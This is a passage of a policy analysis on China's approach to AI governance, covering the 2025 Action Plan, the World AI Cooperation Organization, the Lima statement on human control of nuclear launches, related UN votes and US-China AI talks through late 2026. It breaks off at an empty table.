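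According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation believed that the United States had long tried to shut China out of AI governance. The delegation saw the network of AI safety institutes that the Biden administration had promoted as a way for Western countries to standardize model testing among themselves. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond by building its own system. The delegation's grievance helps to explain why Beijing proposed one five months later.

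### What the Action Plan asks for

The Action Plan grew out of an earlier Chinese document, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it in October 2023, about two weeks before Bletchley, at a gathering of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the document's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): states should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and AI should be a global public good under the framework of the United Nations.

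The 2025 plan turns these principles into thirteen points. The table groups them by subject, using the official text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | Points | What the plan asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and adoption | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Faster development and use of AI; fewer technology barriers; regular safety assessment of systems in public services |
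| Infrastructure and energy | 4, 7 | Data centers, networks and clean power, with help for poorer countries; efficiency standards |
| Open source and data | 5, 6 | Cross-border open-source communities, with safety guidelines; shared datasets; protection of privacy |
| Standards | 8 | Common technical standards on security, industry and ethics |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response and tracing of misuse |
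| Institutions | 11, 13 | Support for two UN bodies on AI; forums for companies and researchers |
| Capacity-building | 12 | Training, joint laboratories, and mutual recognition of safety assessments |

Only point 10 of the Action Plan is entirely about safety, though four or five others touch on it. It calls on governments to assess risks promptly and to sort AI systems into categories and tiers, so that riskier ones get closer supervision. They should also build a system for testing AI, share information about threats and develop an emergency response. Finally, they should spend more on research, including on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model produces a given output.

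Most Western safety researchers would recognize that list. But point 10 does not specify which systems belong in the highest tier or what should happen to a system that fails a test. It also does not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, although the plan's preamble refers to "unprecedented risks" and to keeping AI controllable. China's own text is therefore less explicit about the gravest dangers than the declaration it signed at Bletchley twenty months earlier. If China had signed that declaration out of deep concern about those dangers, one might have expected it to mention them again in a text it drafted alone.

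A more charitable explanation is that China led with data centers and training to win over the plan's wide international audience. Many governments in that audience worry more about being left without AI than about superintelligence.

The 2025 Action Plan does not mention China by name in any of its thirteen points. Almost every sentence begins with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", and the plan calls on "all parties" to act. It also doesn't assign a task to a ministry, commit any money or set a date for a result. Point 12 comes closest to addressing China, but it only encourages "leading countries in AI", which plainly include China, to help developing ones.

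China could carry out some of the plan's measures without a foreign partner, such as regularly assessing the AI that its own hospitals and schools use (point 9) and building its own system for testing models (point 10). Beijing has not promised to do either by a certain date, so outsiders have no deadline to check against and must rely on official assurances. In July 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told reporters that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

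In point 11 of the plan, China supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had already agreed in principle in 2024 to create both, so the plan did not bring them about. The General Assembly settled their terms of reference in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, doubts that they can produce binding rules and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI (Magliveras 2026).

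### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete follow-through is a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in the same week as the Action Plan. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among them, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

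Eight more countries joined WAICO within weeks. SESEC lists the resulting 37 members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The list does not include India or any member of the G7 or the European Union. Apart from China, only Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are both WAICO members and original Bletchley signatories. The two processes therefore involve largely different countries, and the United States takes part only in the Bletchley process.

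Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. China was the first of the 38 founding members at the time to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO then still needed two more to exist in law.

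Unlike the declaration and the plan, the WAICO agreement is a treaty and will create legal obligations. They are light. Magliveras, who goes through the agreement article by article, gives its four purposes as making human-centered AI available to all, widening cooperation, closing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and jointly addressing AI's risks. Its functions include:

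- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encouraging an open-source ecosystem;
- promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI.

None of these functions involves inspecting or testing a member's AI systems, or limiting what it may build. The agreement also confines WAICO to civilian AI. The only obligation Magliveras spells out is that members must pay annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and must settle them even if they leave. A country can withdraw on one year's notice.

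China proposed the organization and will host it, but the voting rules give it no veto. The Council, which includes every member, tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision without China's support. China may gain influence in other ways. Companies, individuals and governments may donate money if the Council agrees, and the organization may earn revenue from projects. Chinese companies are the obvious suppliers for a service that matches members' needs with products.

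Magliveras worries more that WAICO could be too small to matter. He argues that if only three countries ratified the agreement, WAICO would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. But he thinks it could eventually adopt binding principles on AI, which the UN would find hard to ignore. China would then have helped write rules that also applied to China. The agreement doesn't require WAICO to adopt such principles.

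### What China promised in Shanghai in July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time and made the most specific promises in any of these documents (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would also set up AI cooperation centers with the African Union, the Arab League and the main regional groupings of Southeast Asia and Latin America. Two more would serve BRICS, a club of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group centered on China, Russia and Central Asia. China would also give thirty countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

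China made these promises itself, with numbers and a time limit, so by 2031 anyone will be able to check whether it has kept them. But a state racing to lead in AI could also keep them and give up almost nothing. About a thousand training places a year would not delay any frontier model, and the centers would help Chinese companies find customers. The same conference brought agreements on 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

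The language on safety was stronger than a year earlier. Xi called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control", and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The conference ended with a chair's statement, a summary by the host that governments do not sign. Four of its fifteen points concern security (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). In one, the chair warns that frontier AI threatens critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids, and urges "global leading AI enterprises" to proceed prudently and build in guardrails. In another, the chair calls for clear limits on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) may decide.

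These passages serve China's interests too. The companies with the most capable models were American, so a call for leading companies to be prudent applied most to China's rivals. Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that in Chinese diplomacy usually refers to American export controls.

China specialists disagreed about how much the new language meant. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin said the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She was not convinced that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

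Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a small but real shift in how Chinese officials view the safety of the underlying models. She argued that they considered it a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, but have more reason to address it now that those models are close to the frontier. Lu left open whether they do so because the danger is nearer or because foreign customers want reassurance, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

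### Shared rules or influence over them?

Chinese officials present all these steps as support for common rules under the United Nations. They can cite a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that China sponsored in 2024 and that passed by consensus. They can also cite the approval of António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

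Wong and Fedasiuk think China mainly wants markets and influence. They note that cheap Chinese models that anyone can download are already spreading, and that Chinese standards may spread with them. They add that engagement would improve China's reputation even if it were more performance than substance.

The two explanations predict different things.

| | If China mainly wants shared UN rules | If it mainly wants markets and influence | What China has done |
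|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Build up UN bodies | Create bodies that it hosts | Backed the UN bodies and founded WAICO in Shanghai |
| Content | Rules that apply to every country, including China | Training, infrastructure and compatible standards | Offered mostly training, infrastructure and standards |
| Partners | Work hard to include rival AI powers | Concentrate on likely customers | Opened WAICO to all states; attracted mainly developing ones |
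| Its own conduct | Accept limits or outside review | Keep a free hand | Accepted no limits or outside review |

The last row is the most informative. Any government can endorse a UN panel, but one that wanted effective common rules would eventually have to propose a rule that restricted its own AI developers. China has not done so in either the Action Plan or the WAICO agreement. Its emphasis on sovereignty points away from such rules, since any outside check on a country's laboratories would intrude on its sovereignty to some extent.

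The choice of partners is weaker evidence than it looks, because Western governments have their own reasons to stay out of an organization based in Shanghai, and the European Union already has an AI law. Many developing countries also want what China is offering. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observes that the fear of being shut out of an AI economy matters more to governments without frontier laboratories, which is most of them.

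Official Chinese documents give Wong and Fedasiuk some direct support. Colville of the China Media Project found that an expert commentary published alongside China's latest AI safety framework described the framework's purpose as winning international trust and "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". He also notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. Before the WAICO agreement existed, he predicted that the organization would follow the pattern of earlier Chinese schemes for exporting AI products and governance. WAICO's function of matching supply with demand supports that prediction.

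The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Beijing also has an ideological motive, because it wants developing countries to accept a view of AI governance that puts the state first. Carnegie added that America's withdrawal from international rule-making has given Beijing an opening.

WAICO may not succeed. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees it as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. But she notes that China's earlier technology governance organizations have not done especially well, and says she will believe in this one when a wider range of countries has joined.

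The United States also has a commercial motive. Washington has announced plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. If promoting one's own AI in developing countries were a sign of bad faith about safety, it would count against both governments.

Both explanations can be true. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and developing countries, whose support China has cultivated for decades, hold most of the votes. China could therefore sincerely prefer to settle AI rules at the UN and also prefer it because it expects to do well there. The evidence so far is consistent with China wanting common rules as long as it helps write them and they don't restrict its own AI development.

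That conclusion leaves largely open whether China is racing to build superintelligence. A state trying to get there first would want foreign customers and favorable standards, and so would a state that only wanted to sell useful software. If anything, the influence that Wong and Fedasiuk describe depends on wide use of cheap models, and China could gain it without ever having the most powerful ones.

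## Does the agreement on human control of nuclear launches constrain anything?

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration and the Action Plan, the Lima statement would be broken by a specific act: letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It constrains little else, since AI can still detect an apparent attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the decision. China nevertheless declined to make similar promises for most of 2024, which suggests either that the promise had some downside for China or that Beijing saw an advantage in withholding it.

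### From refusal to agreement

The idea came from the United States, Britain and France, which promised in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out their decisions about using nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the working paper does not mention AI. He adds that a draft of a State Department declaration on military AI had the same language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

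The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the three countries' declarations. According to The Washington Times (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council disclosed in June that Chinese officials had rejected the American position at the Geneva talks on AI in May. He described that position as keeping autonomous systems from "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon".

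China was avoiding broader nuclear talks at the time. It had declined to follow up on a November 2023 meeting about nuclear weapons, and wanted the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty against using the weapons first, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, spoke at the same conference as Chhabra and said Beijing was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit its growing arsenal, but he thought it might be prepared to talk about AI.

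Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank that ran an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, reported that the American and Chinese experts taking part had agreed on the aim of human control over launch decisions before the two countries' presidents did.

In September 2024, delegates at a summit on military AI in Seoul, separate from the AI summit held there in May, adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action. It called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Sixty of about a hundred countries endorsed it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department (Global Times, 2024), but did not endorse the text. China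 had backed a similar call to action at the 2023 summit, and the ministry's spokesperson did not explain the refusal (Fox News, 2024).

Two months later Xi affirmed the principle in Lima. This was China's first such statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

China's reversal may be smaller than it looks. The Seoul text applied to "all actions" surrounding the use of nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement applies only to the decision itself. China could have objected to the broad version and accepted the narrow one without changing its position. Chhabra's account suggests that Chinese officials had resisted even the basic principle in Geneva, though his phrase about systems "getting near" a decision is also broader than what Xi accepted.

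### What each government wrote down

Each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting between Biden and Xi, who did not sign a joint document. The American readout is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China released its readout through its state news agency, and its Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) reproduces it in English. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson gave a fuller account of what the presidents had agreed on AI.

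| Subject | White House | Chinese readout | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Omitted | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed" the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed" | The same |
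| Military AI | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | Omitted | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

The nuclear sentence is almost identical in all three texts. In the original Chinese, in the report by Han and Yang, the presidents confirm that humans should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定), which leaves China no obvious loophole. Another item on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), is more explicit than the American text because it specifies human control "instead of AI".

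The Chinese readout omits the passages on AI's risks and on military AI, and it puts the nuclear line near the end. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that this placement might reflect Chinese reluctance. If so, it did not last long. The foreign ministry restored both passages within a day, and the two-sentence item on the government's website devoted one sentence to the nuclear line.

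More importantly, all of these texts differ from the Western declaration of 2022, in which the United States, Britain and France made a promise about their own conduct by writing "we will maintain" human control. Biden and Xi affirmed "the need" for it, which is closer to agreeing on a principle. In Lima, neither government committed to issuing an order, changing a doctrine or telling the other how it would apply the principle.

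### How hard it was to obtain

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defends the statement against the charge that it was too easy. He concedes that hardly any reasonable person would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but says the statement still took more than a year to negotiate. This was partly because Chinese officials are habitually sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, he writes, and partly because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would distance China somewhat from Moscow.

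Sullivan has an interest in presenting the result as an achievement. But the 2024 record supports his main point, because Chhabra disclosed China's rejection five months before anyone knew the negotiations would succeed.

Sullivan made modest claims about the agreement on the day of the meeting. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and said "you need to start somewhere". When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved since Seoul, he answered only that the two sides now had an agreement they had lacked a year earlier.

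His account is some evidence that agreement with China is possible. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would restrain its AI development, because the two presidents did not discuss limiting it.

### What the statement leaves out

A nuclear launch is the last step in a long process. Shanahan lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control. The table shows how far the Lima statement and the 2022 declaration cover each function, on a plain reading.

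| Function | Possible use of AI | Does Lima require human control? | Does the 2022 declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Scheduling maintenance and supplies | No | Probably not |
| Planning | Proposing targets and strike options | No | Yes, if critical to informing a decision |
| Situation monitoring | Detecting launches, sifting intelligence | No | Yes, if critical to informing a decision |
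| Decision-making | Recommending or choosing a response | Only for the choice | Yes |
| Force direction | Transmitting and carrying out orders | Unclear | Yes, if critical to executing a decision |

Neither text prohibits AI in any of these functions. The 2022 declaration would let a computer sort satellite images, for instance, but require a person to control the important steps. The Lima statement would let the computer do the whole assessment.

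Much of the relevant technology also lies outside the nuclear chain of command. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone has more than a hundred nuclear command and communications systems, and that many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on an enemy's troop movements, and the summary might shape a briefing for the president, perhaps without anyone there knowing that AI had contributed to it.

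AI could also make nuclear war more likely without having any role in launching weapons. The Washington Times reported testimony to a congressional commission that AI could process enough sensor data to track truck-mounted missiles and submarines. Nuclear states rely on these weapons surviving an attack so that they can retaliate. Shanahan warns that a government that feared losing them would have more reason to strike early in a crisis. The Lima statement does not restrict this use of AI.

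### A launch decided in minutes

The gap matters most under launch on warning, a policy of firing before an incoming attack lands. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe China as moving towards this posture. Launch on warning is compatible with a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the leader who gives the order believes the enemy has already fired.

Suppose a satellite detects flashes of heat during a naval crisis. An AI model classifies them as twelve missile launches. Other software combines this result with radar data and intercepted messages, and rates an attack as highly likely. A planning tool offers three responses and recommends one. The leader has six minutes to decide. The generals see the same screens and have no time to examine the raw data, so they endorse the assessment, and the leader orders a launch.

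The Lima statement requires only that a human make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments would still be complying with its wording if that person acted on a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

An example with invented figures shows how badly such an assessment could mislead. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day of the crisis is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 days without an attack. Over a million such days, there would be about 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its roughly 1,100 alarms would be genuine. A leader who knew only that the system caught 99% of attacks might think an alarm almost certainly meant a real attack.

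Real systems may be much better or worse than this, and it would be hard to find out which in advance. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command. A system might do well in simulations and fail in a crisis. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignored certain threats. Shanahan adds that people tend to trust machines too much when they are short of time and under stress, as they would be when deciding whether to launch.

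A broader promise, such as the 2022 declaration, would help only partly. It would require trained officers to remain in control of the assessment as well as the order. They might catch an error in the assessment, but they would face the same deadline. Giving leaders more time to decide would probably reduce the danger more than any wording about human control.

### What is known about AI in China's nuclear forces

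Outsiders know very little about how China uses AI in its nuclear forces. The Washington Times reported in June 2024 that China's plans for AI in nuclear command were unknown. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he expected AI to enter the command systems over the next decade and considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

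In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping humans in authority. That plan complies with the Lima statement. China could be doing the same, or much less, and the statement gives the United States no right to check.

Verification would be difficult even if China agreed to it. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but would struggle to count algorithms, let alone establish what each one can do. A country could install software that launches weapons automatically without making any change visible in satellite photographs. So although the Lima statement is precise, compliance with it would be very hard to observe.

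### What the promise cost China

Xi had reasons apart from the agreement to keep nuclear launches under human control. The Communist Party commands the armed forces directly, through the Central Military Commission, which he chairs. A leadership so concerned with political control of its army is unlikely to want a computer that can fire missiles without its approval. China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first also makes speed less valuable, since a state prepared to absorb an attack before retaliating has less need to automate its response.

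But that policy can create a reason to automate. A state that expects to be hit first has to worry that the attack will kill everyone with authority to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated, and Russia reportedly still uses it, according to The Washington Times. The Lima principle would rule out a Chinese system that left such a decision to AI. China may therefore have given up a system that a military planner could want, though there is no public sign that it intended to build one.

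The refusal in Seoul is the best evidence that China gave something up by making the promise. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, offered several explanations for the refusal in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. China might have feared that accepting the principle would bring pressure to reveal more about its nuclear weapons and command systems. It might have wanted to protest against American restrictions on chips, or to avoid endorsing a mostly Western-led text on a point that Russia opposed. The blueprint also contained many other commitments on military AI that could limit China's options later. Zhao said it was hard to tell whether the nuclear clause was the main obstacle, and noted that Chinese nuclear experts had largely supported the principle.

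These explanations have different implications. Pressure for transparency would be a real disadvantage to a government that is expanding its arsenal in secret. A protest over chips would mean only that the promise had bargaining value, because a government can withhold a promise to get something in return even if it would give up nothing by making it.

If China was bargaining, it is unclear what it got in return. In Lima, Xi complained about the chip restrictions, but Sullivan told reporters that Biden had defended them and that his team would urge the next administration to keep them. Beijing may have wanted to part with Biden on good terms, or to show Donald Trump, who would take office two months later, that it was willing to make agreements, but its motive isn't clear from the readouts.

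China would face these drawbacks whether or not it was racing to build the most powerful AI. In either case, it would value control over its missiles, dislike transparency and risk annoying Russia. A racing China would give up no chips, data centers or research by making the promise, so the agreement is weak evidence for or against the race narrative (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

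In December 2025, a year after Lima, China had the chance to endorse a wider promise when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted under Mexico's leadership, on AI in the systems nuclear states use to command their weapons. Governments have paid increasing attention to military AI since 2023, including at the UN, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict.

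The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The text takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other governments to make similar affirmations, but it is not legally binding.

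The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and China abstained along with India and Pakistan. According to RSIS, the three Western powers objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first.

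Governments that voted against the resolution or abstained do not necessarily want machines to launch missiles. Britain and France opposed it even though their own declaration goes further than the Lima agreement. India's delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve command systems and that some of the concepts needed more discussion. Switzerland voted in favor but thought the text could have acknowledged that AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

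China's abstention fits its conduct in 2024. China accepts that humans should make the final decision, but avoids wider commitments about the systems that inform that decision. The United States took a harder line than China in this vote, although it had supported wider language in 2022.

The Assembly also approved a broader resolution on military AI that year, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

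However, neither country looks eager to accept limits. At a later summit on military AI, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a joint declaration, but China and the United States declined, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi apparently agreed on something broader than the Lima statement when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterward that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

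The scope of the understanding is uncertain because Bessent described it three ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

A drone that picks its own target during a battle makes a military decision, so the first version would require a person to take part. The other two might allow the drone to act alone if a commander had ordered the operation. Both armies are investing in autonomous weapons, so the first version would restrict them a great deal. The last would change little, because commanders already order major operations.

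Neither government has released a written text of the agreement, which could settle the question, and Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks contained it. In China's more general account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column *The AI arms race has a new front*. That is consistent with what Bessent said, but it does not confirm a specific promise about military decisions.

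In Lima, both governments published nearly the same sentence, so either could quote it back to the other. The Shenzhen understanding, by contrast, rests on one American official's description, and China could dispute his wording without contradicting anything it has published. The understanding does suggest that the idea behind the Lima statement survived the change of president, since any of Bessent's three versions would include a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan had admitted in 2024 that he had no assurance from Trump's team that the idea would survive.

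## What do China's AI talks with the United States show about what it wants?

China's AI talks with the United States suggest that it wants relief from American controls on advanced chips and some protection from accidents and attacks involving powerful AI. Talks can reveal more than a declaration because negotiators must choose which subjects to raise and what they would trade for them. At the first meeting, in 2024, Chinese officials protested against the chip controls. In 2026 they kept talking even as Washington tightened those controls again. The published texts do not mention how fast either country should develop AI, so the talks reveal little about whether China would accept a slower pace.

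### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed on the need for government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials from the two countries held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's list of participants, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, science ministry, planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry, and from the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission.

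Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American technical experts wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese foreign-policy officials wanted relief from export controls. The American list complicates this account slightly because four of the six Chinese bodies on it deal with science, industry or the regulation of technology. Beijing could have sent specialists from those bodies, but the list does not name the Chinese officials or show who spoke.

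Each government's summary of the meeting included a complaint about the other. The Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". In the Chinese summary, quoted in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), China "expressed a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI. The American summary does not mention chips or export controls.

Official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years after the first round in Geneva. According to RSIS, neither government had expected much from Geneva, and a week after the meeting RSIS warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. The change of president can explain the gap only from January 2025. In the eight months before that, the mismatch of agendas was probably more important, and both governments contributed to it. The halt is therefore poor evidence that China had lost interest.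 The two governments also kept negotiating on AI in other settings, and six months after Geneva the presidents met at Lima and affirmed human control over nuclear launches.

China's conduct in Geneva in 2024 suggests it cared more about chips than about extreme risks. A state racing to build superintelligence would have that priority, but so would one that wanted chips to run AI in its factories and hospitals.

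### Why the talks resumed

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. She writes that they then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed to them. That worry would give Beijing a selfish reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

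During Trump's summit in Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). China's state news agency was less specific, announcing an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

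Bessent also said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. His explanation is compatible with Lee's, because a country that is behind also has more to fear from its rival's models.

### The September agreement

Officials took four months to hold the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. It took place in New York on 20 September, during economic and trade consultations between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade with the United States. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade talks and then mentions in a single sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that, according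 to Bessent, the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

The proposal became part of the Washington summit's results a few days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agree to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November 2026, and to create a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

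*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which is almost identical apart from Trump's term "super intelligence" and a deadline of "by November 2026". Both governments therefore put the dialogue and the channel in writing, but neither passage defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or mentions the protocol that Bessent announced in May.

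Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing on the summit gives a better idea of what China hoped to gain. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says the presidents agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and that the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". The second remark fits China's campaign against technology restrictions, although he did not mention chips in that passage.

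### Shenzhen and the promised November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected that in the next stage the two countries would share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was more ambitious than the September text, but it was one government's expectation.

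Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. In public, however, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The claim that the presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions comes from Bessent's spoken account.

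By early December 2026 the promises stood roughly as follows.

| Promise | Form | Known result |
|---|---|---|
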